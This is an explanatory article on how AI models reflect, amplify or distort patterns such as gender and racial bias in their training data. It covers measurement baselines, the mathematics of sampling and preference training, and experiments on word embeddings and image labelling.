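# How AI models reflect and amplify patterns in their input data

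## What it means to reflect, amplify or distort data

AI models learn patterns from data such as text, images and records of past decisions. These patterns include grammar and facts about the world, but also social stereotypes, mistakes and sometimes deliberately planted falsehoods. Hardly anyone disputes that models reproduce such patterns, but people disagree about how strongly. Many critics hold that models exaggerate the patterns in their data, and that employers, hospitals and governments then act on the exaggerated version. Others hold that models mostly give back what people put in. Testing either view requires specifying what the model is compared with, because "the model amplifies bias" has no definite meaning without a comparison.

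### How a model learns

Modern AI models learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers write by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this usually works. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called weights. During training, the model produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve outputs that are wrong. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" far more often than "he" does in the training text, the model becomes more likely to predict "she". No step in training separates stereotypes from rules of grammar, since both help with prediction.

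Training happens in stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and produces a "base model". In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples of good answers, then reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. Each stage uses its own data, including the preferences of the people who rate answers, so a bias in the finished model may come from the data used at any stage.

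Context is the material a model receives at the time of use, such as a question, a document or search results. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on. If a recruiter asks a model to rank ten applicants, their CVs are context. If the model learned in training to associate women's colleges with rejection, that association is stored in its weights and can affect every ranking it makes. A false statement in one CV affects only the conversations that include that CV. Errors in context can still spread, however, because a search tool can put the same false web page into many conversations. Some products also save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains.

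### Bias and its baseline

In the statistical sense, a bias is a systematic link between a group and an outcome or description, whether or not the link is unfair. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025), a philosophical paper on where bias in computer systems comes from, illustrates this with alphabetical order. In US census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had a surname starting with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. Sorting a conference queue by surname therefore sorts it partly by race, but harms nobody. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in the same way, then ran short of teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start.

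Measuring a bias requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly affect the result, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose men hold 60% of the jobs in some occupation but make up 70% of the people in that occupation in a model's training texts, perhaps because journalists quote men more often. When users ask for a story about someone in that occupation, the model writes about a man 85% of the time. The table shows how that output and three other possible outputs would be classified.

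| Share of men in the output | Compared with the data (70%) | Compared with the world (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | amplification | amplification |
| 70% | reflection | amplification |
| 60% | weakening | reflection |
| 40% | distortion | distortion |

A model reflects a pattern when its output shows the pattern about as strongly as the baseline does, and amplifies it when the output shows it more strongly. A model distorts the data when its output shows a pattern the baseline lacks or reverses one, for example by portraying a mostly male job as mostly female. People are a third possible baseline. If volunteers asked to write the same story chose a man 90% of the time, a model that chose a man 85% of the time would be slightly less biased than the volunteers.

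The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the output with the data shows whether training strengthened the pattern, and comparing it with the world shows whether readers get a false picture. Someone deciding whether to replace a human writer or recruiter with a model needs to compare the model with people. In the invented case, the output differed from the world by 25 points, and 10 of those were already in the data. Training on data that matched the world would remove those 10, but whether it would also remove the other 15 depends on why the model added them.

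Researchers use the word "amplification" with all three baselines. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automated scoring of English learners' work, defines it as a gap between groups that is larger in a model's predictions than in its training data. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compares models with people who do the same task. Plečko's *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares models with the real world, as measured by three large US surveys, and classes each result as amplifying, dampening or reversing. Plečko had ten openly downloadable models generate people like those in the surveys, then compared the racial and sex gaps, splitting each gap by causal route (for example, directly from race or through education and income). Of the gaps that disadvantage a group in reality, each model amplified between 15% and 44% and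 reversed between 7% and 44%. In six of the ten models, dampening was the most common result. A single model can therefore amplify some gaps while dampening or reversing others, so the claim that models amplify bias is at best true of some patterns in some models.

Whether a model appears to amplify a pattern can depend on which part of its training data is used for comparison. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examines Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. The model seemed to amplify the link between gender and occupation when researchers compared its images with all training pictures whose captions named the occupation. But many of those captions also mentioned gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. When they used only pictures whose captions left gender out, the amplification disappeared. Another team, in *How I Met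 Your Bias* (2025), lacked the training-set figure for Stable Diffusion and rightly, though unusually, wrote that they "cannot conclude whether there is bias amplification".

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the stories had a higher share of women than US labour statistics report. Each post-training stage raised the odds of a female character, which ended at about three times those in the base model. The data for the first post-training stage do not explain this shift, because words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly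 with men.

The ranking of jobs from "male" to "female" nonetheless survived post-training. The model kept the stereotype but shifted the overall level of women's share, a distinction that would be lost by calling the model simply "biased" or "unbiased". There are two reasons for caution. Gadhia and colleagues chose the occupations partly because they showed contrasting patterns, although the base model overstated women's share in nearly all of the 84 candidates. They also traced only one of the model's training datasets, so the shift may come from another.

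### The argument as a chain of claims

The popular argument that AI amplifies bias runs together several claims, each of which could be true or false by itself:

1. Data carry patterns, among them social biases, errors and planted falsehoods.
2. Models learn those patterns.
3. Models strengthen some of them.
4. The outputs then misrepresent people or facts.
5. Anyone who can alter the data can alter the model (deliberate tampering of this kind is called data poisoning).
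6. Organisations act on the outputs.
7. Their actions become new data, from which later models learn.

The claims depend on each other less than they appear to. Even if the third claim, about amplification, were false, a model that merely reflected an employer's past discrimination would still discriminate, and on a larger scale than any one recruiter. Data poisoning doesn't require amplification either, only a model that learns what it is given. But the seventh claim, about feedback loops, matters far more if the third is true, because a loop that strengthens a pattern slightly on each pass could eventually make it much stronger instead of just preserving it.

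### Mirror or amplifier

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote, in an exchange later collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. LeCun argued that the tool had learned from photographs of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He favoured equalising how often each category appears in training. His position was mainstream, and Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) had already described the "bias-fixers" as the orthodoxy and quoted his earlier remark that "Bias in data can be fixed."

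Other researchers objected at once. One replied that systems often amplify a small bias in the data. Another argued that even photographs of the whole American population would yield mostly white faces if training minimised the average error, because that choice favours the majority. LeCun then listed further causes, including the model's design, its training objective and the way people deploy it, but maintained that data are the main cause. Stinson objects on different grounds, arguing that some data cannot be fixed; correcting the Toronto data, for example, would have meant giving children new surnames.

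The image of AI as a mirror is most closely associated with the philosopher Shannon Vallor, author of the book *The AI Mirror* (2024). Vallor told New Humanist that the data are like light and the algorithm is like the mirror's surface, and that training aims to reproduce "the same patterns found in the original data". This resembles LeCun's position, but Vallor also writes, in a passage quoted in the review *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, that "mirrors also magnify, occlude, and distort what is captured in their frame". In a Nonprofit Quarterly interview also titled *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor adds that no algorithm is neutral, that algorithms can strengthen harmful patterns, and that billions of people hardly appear in the data. Vallor's remedy includes better design as well as better data. Vallor uses the metaphor mainly to challenge the idea that AI is a mind, and it gives little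 support to the view that cleaner data would be enough.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models' forecasting errors across categories of questions with the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. The two were closely correlated (0.87), and the paper concluded that the models had inherited human biases. However, the correlation would be the same if the models' errors were all twice as large as the human ones. The result is therefore good evidence that models learn human biases, but it doesn't show whether they amplify them.

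Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make the most forceful opposing case in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary that presents no new data. They reject the mirror explanation outright. They write that studies typically find stronger biases in model output than in either the training data or the people who produced it. They hold that models also acquire biases the data never contained, such as a preference for text written by other language models, and prejudices about invented groups that no training text could have described. On their account, many biases grow from one generation of models to the next, and post-training teaches models to deny biases that still drive their decisions. They also describe a "vicious loop" in which people who work with a biased model adopt its preferences, their decisions produce biased outcomes, and those outcomes enter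 the next model's training data.

These claims need testing, and the claim of amplification has an apparent problem. Marin-Llobet and colleagues fairly complain that nearly all the research they cite came from outsiders with no access to training data. Most of those studies therefore cannot have compared output with the data directly. They must usually have compared it with people or the world, and a model can show a stronger pattern than either while repeating its data exactly, like the invented model that writes about men 70% of the time. Two of the five works cited for amplification are by Lehr and Banaji themselves. Lehr also declares a stake in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models, and states that it did not fund the commentary and does not expect to profit from it.

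The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call cleaner data valuable but probably insufficient, and LeCun conceded that data are not the only cause. They disagree about how much bias would remain in a model trained on good data.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Telling whether a model reflects, amplifies or distorts its data requires access to both the data and the output, which few people have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent. Open models are the exception. For *How far can bias go?* (2024), researchers searched the three-trillion-token text collection behind an earlier OLMo model (a token is a word or part of one). They counted gendered words in sentences that named any of 220 occupations, then questioned the model about the same occupations. Studies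 like this can distinguish learning a pattern from strengthening it, but most use models smaller than the ones the public uses. Mathematical theory can show that a learner must exaggerate under stated conditions, but experiments are needed to find out how often real systems meet those conditions.

An audit tests a finished model from outside by varying the input and comparing the outputs, and it works on commercial systems too. It can show that a model portrays or judges groups differently, but not how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from training. In poisoning experiments, researchers know exactly what they planted, but they still have to show that an outsider could get the same material into a real training set.

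Evidence about what happens after a model produces its output has to come from people and organisations. Experiments that assign recommendations at random can show that a biased recommendation changes choices, but usually in a made-up task with little at stake. Records of hiring systems in use concern real applicants, but seldom show whom the employer would have picked without the software. Case reports can establish that a particular harm occurred and sometimes how, but they can't show how often such harms occur, because journalists and investigators choose cases where something went wrong. The claim that actions become new data is the hardest to check. Researchers can reproduce this loop quickly in a laboratory by training one model on another's output, but they decide how much fresh human data to mix in. Checking the claim outside the laboratory would require following the same organisation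 through several generations of its models.

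## Theory: why a learner can exaggerate a pattern

A model can estimate exactly how common a pattern is and still exaggerate it, because choosing what to output is a separate step. Training on human preferences can then exaggerate the pattern further. A different problem is that a single model serving both a large group and a small one may make more errors about the small group than are unavoidable given the data.

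### Choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose women appear in 66% of the cooking pictures in a training set and men in the other 34%. The model must then label the cook in new pictures that give no clue to gender. If it always answers "woman", it will be right 66% of the time. If it answers "woman" for a random 66% of the pictures, its answers will match the proportions in the data, but it will be right only 55% of the time (0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.55). Training a model to be right as often as possible therefore teaches it to answer "woman" for all of these pictures, which raises the share of women from 66% in the data to 100% in the output.

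The model's estimate is correct throughout. If it reported "66% likely to be a woman" for each picture instead of choosing a label, its output would reflect the data exactly.

Most pictures do contain clues, such as clothing or hair, and these reduce the exaggeration. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated by how much in a simple case. They assume that each clue follows a bell curve within each class, that the clues are otherwise unrelated, and that the classifier (a model that assigns labels) is the most accurate one possible. The result then depends on only two numbers: the share p of the commoner class, and the distance D between the averages of the two classes, measured in units of their spread. With k = ln(p/(1 − p)), the share of pictures that the classifier labels "woman" is

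p·Φ(k/D + D/2) + (1 − p)·Φ(k/D − D/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For p = 0.66 and D = 1, the classifier says "woman" for 88% of the women and 56% of the men, which makes 77% overall. Weaker clues (D = 0.5) raise the figure to 91%, and stronger ones (D = 2) lower it to 69%. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier doesn't exaggerate at all, because neither label is the better default.

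Real data roughly follow the formula. In a dataset for predicting diabetes, the more common class also makes up 66% of the examples, and D is 1.15. The formula gives an excess of about 9 percentage points, and Leino and colleagues measured 8. They also cite an image model for which women outnumbered men among cooks by two to one in the data and by five to one in the model's predictions.

Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable because any correction makes the classifier less accurate. That is true, but the loss of accuracy can be small. In the example with D = 1, moving the cut-off until 66% of the labels are "woman" lowers accuracy from about 73% to 72%.

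They found another kind that developers can avoid. When training examples are scarce, gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights in small steps, puts too much weight on weak clues. If most of the weak clues point to the same class, the errors add up in favour of that class, even when both classes are equally common. In simulations, this effect shrank as the number of examples rose from 100 to 1,000. Removing the overweighted weak clues also reduced it without harming accuracy.

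### Sharpened sampling

Text and image generators usually draw an answer at random according to their probabilities. If those probabilities are right, drawing from them unchanged keeps women's share at 66%. Many products sharpen the probabilities first, using a setting called temperature (T). The program raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one again. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives

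0.66² / (0.66² + 0.34²) = 0.4356 / 0.5512 ≈ 0.79

so women's share rises to 79%. Lower temperatures bring the output closer to the likeliest answer every time, while temperatures above one weaken the pattern.

| Temperature | Power (1/T) | Women's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 93% |
| close to 0 | very large | close to 100% |

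An even split stays even at every temperature. Rare answers lose the largest share of their probability when the distribution is sharpened. With two possible answers, for example, one with a probability of 10% falls to about 1% at T = 0.5.

Plain sampling avoids amplification only if the model's probabilities are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, before any post-training, often have accurate probabilities. If 66% of a base model's sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, that answer is correct about 66% of the time. This supports the idea that pre-training alone mostly reflects patterns in the data rather than amplifying them. However, the tests used questions with correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about social patterns.

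### Training on human preferences

A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer y a score, or reward, r(y). The developers then train the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and q(y) is the new one, training aims to maximise

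Σ q(y)·r(y) − β·Σ q(y)·ln(q(y)/p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible q step by step. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β·ln(q(y)/p(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives ln q(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

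q(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add an assumption about the people who compare the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour an answer for being typical as well as for being good. Zhang and colleagues call this "typicality bias" and use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. They write the reward as r(y) = u(y) + α·ln p(y), where u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Substituting this into the formula for q gives

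q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(u(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the original probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. This power is greater than 1 if raters have any preference for typical answers. If α equals β, the power is 2, and 66% becomes 79%, as it does at a temperature of 0.5.

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct, but the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, though in one of these datasets the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

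This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weak evidence of how much it matters. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clearer writing may be both more probable and better. The estimates of α also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula, with β at 0.1, would give a power of 6.7 and turn 66% into 99%. But if every answer is 100 tokens long, the weight on the whole answer's log-probability is 100 times smaller, so the power is about 1.06 and 66% becomes 67%.

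The formula also sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, not of traits such as a character's gender. Suppose a model can write three different stories about a female cook, each with a probability of 22%, and one about a male cook, with a probability of 34%. The cook is a woman 66% of the time, but squaring the four probabilities lowers that share to 56%, and always choosing the most likely story would make every cook a man. Typicality bias can therefore weaken a majority trait if the texts with that trait are much more varied than the others.

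Preference training can exaggerate patterns even when raters don't care about typicality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines what happens when raters disagree. If a share s of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the standard reward model sets the difference between the two rewards at ln(s/(1 − s)). At the optimum, this raises the raters' odds, s/(1 − s), to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If the original model gave A and B equally often and β is 0.1, an 80% majority of raters makes the new model choose A 99.9999% of the time, and a 66% majority makes it choose A 99.9% of the time. This amplifies the raters' preference, which may be unrelated to the pre-training data.

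As a remedy, Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the original model. At one setting, the model gives each answer in proportion to its support among raters, adjusted for the original model's own leanings. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between that setting and standard training. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset, and much of this disagreement was probably noise, which favouring the majority helps to filter out.

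Preference training can also weaken a pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, at the optimum, a trait becomes more common if its covariance with exp(r/β) among the original model's answers is positive, and less common if it is negative. Roughly, a trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to get higher rewards. In the cooking example, the original odds are 1.94 to 1 in favour of women. A reward that doubled the relative weight of answers about men would cut the odds to 0.97 to 1, so women's share would fall to 49%. In the OLMo 3 stories, women became more common after every stage of post-training. One possible explanation is that the reward favoured women.

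### When one model serves two groups

A model can portray a group in the right proportion and still make more errors about its members than about members of other groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of such gaps for ridge regression. This method predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and chooses the weights to keep both the squared errors and the weights themselves small.

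In their setting there are two groups, each with its own spread of features, its own true relation between features and outcome, and its own amount of random error in the outcomes. They compare one shared model, f, with separate models f₁ and f₂, each trained on a single group. If R₁ and R₂ are the average errors on new members of each group, then

- the expected gap is EDD = |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|
- the observed gap is ODD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)|
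- amplification means that ADD = ODD/EDD is greater than 1

For example, if training a separate model for each group gives errors of 10 and 14, the expected gap is 4. If the shared model has errors of 12 and 20, the observed gap is 8, so ADD is 8/4 = 2. ADD should be read together with the two gaps, because a small observed gap can produce a huge ratio if the expected gap is close to zero.

To study the effect of model size, Subramonian and colleagues pass the features through a random transformation with m adjustable outputs, which imitates a very simple neural network. They assume that features follow bell curves and that the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow very large while their ratios stay fixed. Their main theorem then gives the shared model's error for each group s as

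R_s(f) ≃ B_s + V_s

where B_s is the error from systematic misfit and V_s is the error that comes from noise in the training outcomes. A set of equations determines both terms. V_s includes noise from both groups, so unreliable records about one group can make predictions worse for the other.

The theory predicts that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. If there are more features than examples, ADD peaks when the model has as many parameters as examples, and it stays above 1 for larger models. Amplification in large models is worst when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Very small models have an ADD of about 1.

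Regularisation, which in ridge regression is the penalty on large weights, also affects ADD. Subramonian and colleagues treat a weaker penalty as equivalent to longer training, a reasonable approximation for this method. With a strong penalty or short training, ADD stays close to 1. As the penalty weakens or training continues, ADD generally rises above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and falls below 1 in models with fewer. There may therefore be a best penalty or stopping time, which developers would have to find by testing.

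Training one model on two groups can narrow the gap between their error rates. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate model for each colour, the error rates were very different, because the green model learned from worse labels. A shared model did about equally well on both colours, because the rule it learned from the red digits also worked for the green ones.

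Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, ask instead how long gradient descent takes to learn about a small group. They write the model's total error, or loss, as

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

where θ stands for all the model's weights, L₁ is the majority's contribution and L₀ the minority's. A point where L₁ alone is flat is a "stereotypical" predictor, because it ignores the minority's data. A point where the total L is flat is a "representative" one. Their first theorem assumes that L₁ curves clearly around each of its flat points, with curvature of at least δ, and that the slope and curvature of L₀ never exceed a much smaller number τ. It also requires the curvature to change smoothly. Each stereotypical predictor then has exactly one representative partner, and the distance between them is at most 4τ/δ.

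A model that has ignored the minority can have almost the same weights as one that has learned from it too. In an image network with a minority of about 3%, the two sets of weights differed by only 0.6% of their overall size, but moving from one to the other took an average of 469 passes through the training data.

Closeness makes the change slow because the slope of the loss is tiny there. Almost everywhere else, steps that reduce the total loss also reduce the majority's loss. Bachoc and colleagues show that if training first arrives at a stereotypical predictor, the extra time it needs to cut the remaining distance to a fraction ε is at least

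(1/Λ)·ln(1/ε)

where Λ is the greatest curvature of the total loss. They illustrate this with a model that has a single weight x, a majority loss of x²/2 and a minority loss of δ(x − c)²/2. The majority's best value is 0 and the minority's is c. With δ = 0.01, a starting point of −2c and a step size of 0.01, training takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and roughly 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance.

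Longer training can help the minority only slightly in the same example, because one weight cannot suit both groups. The final value is only c/101, almost as far from the minority's best value as 0 was. A larger network can fit both groups, which helps to explain the results for image networks. Bachoc and colleagues cut one of ten classes to 1% of its normal size, then measured how much longer the rare class took than the whole dataset to reach 90% accuracy. It took 450% longer in a network with 543,000 parameters and 145% longer in one with 42 million. When the class kept 80% of its pictures, there was no delay. In census data where women with high incomes made up 3% of the examples, the delay was 416%.

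Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but in the ridge-regression theory of Subramonian and colleagues, both can widen the gap between groups. Bachoc and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on the training examples, while Subramonian and colleagues measure error on new cases. A large network can memorise 50 rare pictures and still do badly on new ones, so longer training is safe advice only for developers who also test the model on new members of the small group. The two theories don't conflict on regularisation, because Bachoc and colleagues mention it only as a way to make the loss mathematically well behaved.

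### How far the theory applies to large language models

The argument about most likely answers and temperature applies to a language model of any size, because it concerns only what a program does with the probabilities. The result for preference training is less certain to apply, because it describes an optimum that real training may never reach. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods omit the KL penalty. Without it the formula no longer holds, and the best strategy is to give the answer with the highest reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) shows that in the special case where the reward is the original model's log-probability and there is no penalty, the optimum is always the most likely answer. Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee variety either, because *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows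 that the optimum still tends to be concentrated under common settings, such as a weak penalty.

Finished models can put nearly all their probability on one option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the responses were the same option. For some prompts, the odds favoured the model's top option by over a million to one, too much for any available temperature setting to correct.

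Concentrated output alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study that traced the loss of variety to preference training, and another that traced a model's frequent use of a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In the second case, the model may simply have reflected a narrow dataset.

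Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, has no built-in tendency to exaggerate. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure concentration by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They prove that this probability can differ between the model and the data by no more than the square root of the KL divergence between their answer distributions, so the difference must vanish as the model learns the data more closely. With limited data, the model's answers can be either too similar or too varied. They tested four small language models on three social surveys. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did, and with enough fine-tuning data all four came close to the human level. However, the measure doesn't capture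 which answers are common, so a model that swapped the shares of women and men would get the same score as one that had them right.

Preference training also seems to leave much of the original pattern intact inside the model. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers together with their probabilities, a method they call "verbalized sampling". When they asked for a US state in the ordinary way, the model kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over states, its answer closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The improvement may not come from stating the probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling covered about as many different answers as a plain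 request for all of them, and sometimes fewer. The paper counted distinct answers in that comparison but did not check whether their proportions were right.

The theories about unequal groups are the hardest to apply to language models because they assume two clearly defined groups, while text describes many overlapping ones. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified network often cannot learn to reproduce even one standard artificial neuron, so amplification may work differently in real networks. Bachoc and colleagues allow for more complex networks, and in preliminary tests they saw the same delay with AdamW, a training method widely used for language models. But their experiments used images and census records, so they did not test whether language models learn about small groups equally late.

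## Experiments in which the training data are known

In theory, a model can exaggerate, reproduce or weaken a pattern in its training data, depending on the conditions. Researchers who have both the model and the data can find out which happens in practice by counting how often the pattern appears in the data and in the model's output. Most have worked with small models and public datasets. In the earliest studies, researchers tested only whether models learn human associations from text.

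### What word associations reveal about a text

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. An algorithm calculates the numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) tested whether embeddings made from ordinary web pages contain the biases that psychologists measure in people.

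Psychologists often use the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when the task pairs flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when it pairs them the other way round. The difference in speed measures the strength of the association. Embeddings have no reaction times, so the researchers used the similarity between lists of numbers instead. For each flower or insect w they calculated

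s(w) = average similarity of w to pleasant words − average similarity of w to unpleasant words

The effect size is the average s of the flowers minus the average s of the insects, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the flowers and insects. It cannot exceed 2. An early draft of the work, by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, gives these results alongside those from people:

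| Closer to "pleasant" | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers rather than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments rather than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American rather than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the human and embedding figures directly, because the human figures depend on how much people differ from one another and the embedding figures depend on how much words differ. The embeddings' higher numbers in two of the three rows are therefore not evidence of amplification.

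They also took names from a field experiment in which economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and changed only the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the embeddings, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.28 or 1.50 depending on the list of pleasant words. This shows that the text contains an association that a hiring program built on these embeddings could learn. It doesn't show that the program would discriminate, since closeness to words like "joy" is only a stand-in for an interview offer.

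Embeddings reflect facts in the same way. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared each occupation's closeness to words for women with women's share of that occupation in the United States. Women's share accounted for 46% of the variation in closeness. In embeddings made from each decade's texts, the average gender association of occupations rose and fell with women's share of the jobs. Occupations' associations with Asian Americans also followed employment figures over time.

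Researchers can use a model to find out what a body of text contains, even when the text is too large for anyone to read. Caliskan and colleagues describe the biases in text as "recoverable and accurate imprints" of history. But these results show only which associations exist and how they rank, and the ranking would be the same if the embeddings had doubled the strength of every association. To detect amplification, researchers need to measure the same quantity in the data and in the output.

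### Measuring amplification in labelled pictures

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed a measure that many later studies adopted or corrected. Their models label both the activity or object in a picture and the gender of the person. For an activity or object o and a group g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures that have both labels and the sum runs over all groups g′. If 66 of 100 cooking pictures show women, b(cooking, woman) is 0.66. With two genders, a score above 0.5 counts as a bias towards that gender. Writing b* for the score in the training data and b̃ for the score in the model's labels on new pictures, the mean amplification is

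(1/|O|) · Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)]

where |O| is the number of activities or objects and the sum includes only the pairs for which b* is above 0.5. In their illustration, the score for women and cooking rises from 0.66 to 0.84, which adds 0.18 to the sum.

"Men Also Like Shopping" (2017) tested a model on about 60,000 pictures of 212 activities. It measured amplification as the increase, from the training pictures to the model's labels, in the share of whichever gender was already more common in an activity. The mean increase was 5 percentage points, or 7.2 points for activities in which that gender's initial share was above 70%. Some changes were much larger. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the training pictures but 12% in the model's labels, and their share of people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. However, only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average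 reflects large increases in a minority of them. In a second dataset, which covered 66 kinds of object, the mean was 3.6 points and 66% of the objects showed amplification.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy leaves the trained model alone and changes how it chooses labels. It requires men's predicted share of each activity to stay within a margin γ of their share in the training data:

b* − γ ≤ predicted share ≤ b* + γ

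"Men Also Like Shopping" (2017) describes a method that keeps the gender ratio predicted for each label within 0.05 of the ratio in the training data. An algorithm labels all the new pictures, finds the ratios that fall outside this limit, adjusts the scores of the labels responsible, and repeats this up to 100 times. On test pictures, this reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, while the usual measures of accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. The method has to process a large batch of pictures together, because a single picture has no gender ratio. It also keeps predictions close to the training data without correcting any imbalance in those data.

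*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows that the earlier measure of bias amplification can score amplification as a reduction in bias when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 90 pictures show men, 30 of whom are painting, and 30 pictures show women, 20 of whom are painting. Painting is linked with women, since 67% of the women paint and only 33% of the men do. But men are 30 of the 50 painters, so the earlier measure counts painting as a male activity. A model that labelled every woman as painting and no man as painting would amplify the link with women as much as possible, but it would score −0.6, which would normally indicate a large reduction in bias.

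In the object dataset, which contains real pictures, 56% of the people pictured with ovens were men, so the measure classed ovens as male. But men outnumbered women in the whole dataset by about 2.5 to 1, so ovens were linked with women. When the model lowered men's share of the people pictured with ovens by 10 points, the measure recorded a decrease in bias, although the link with women had grown stronger.

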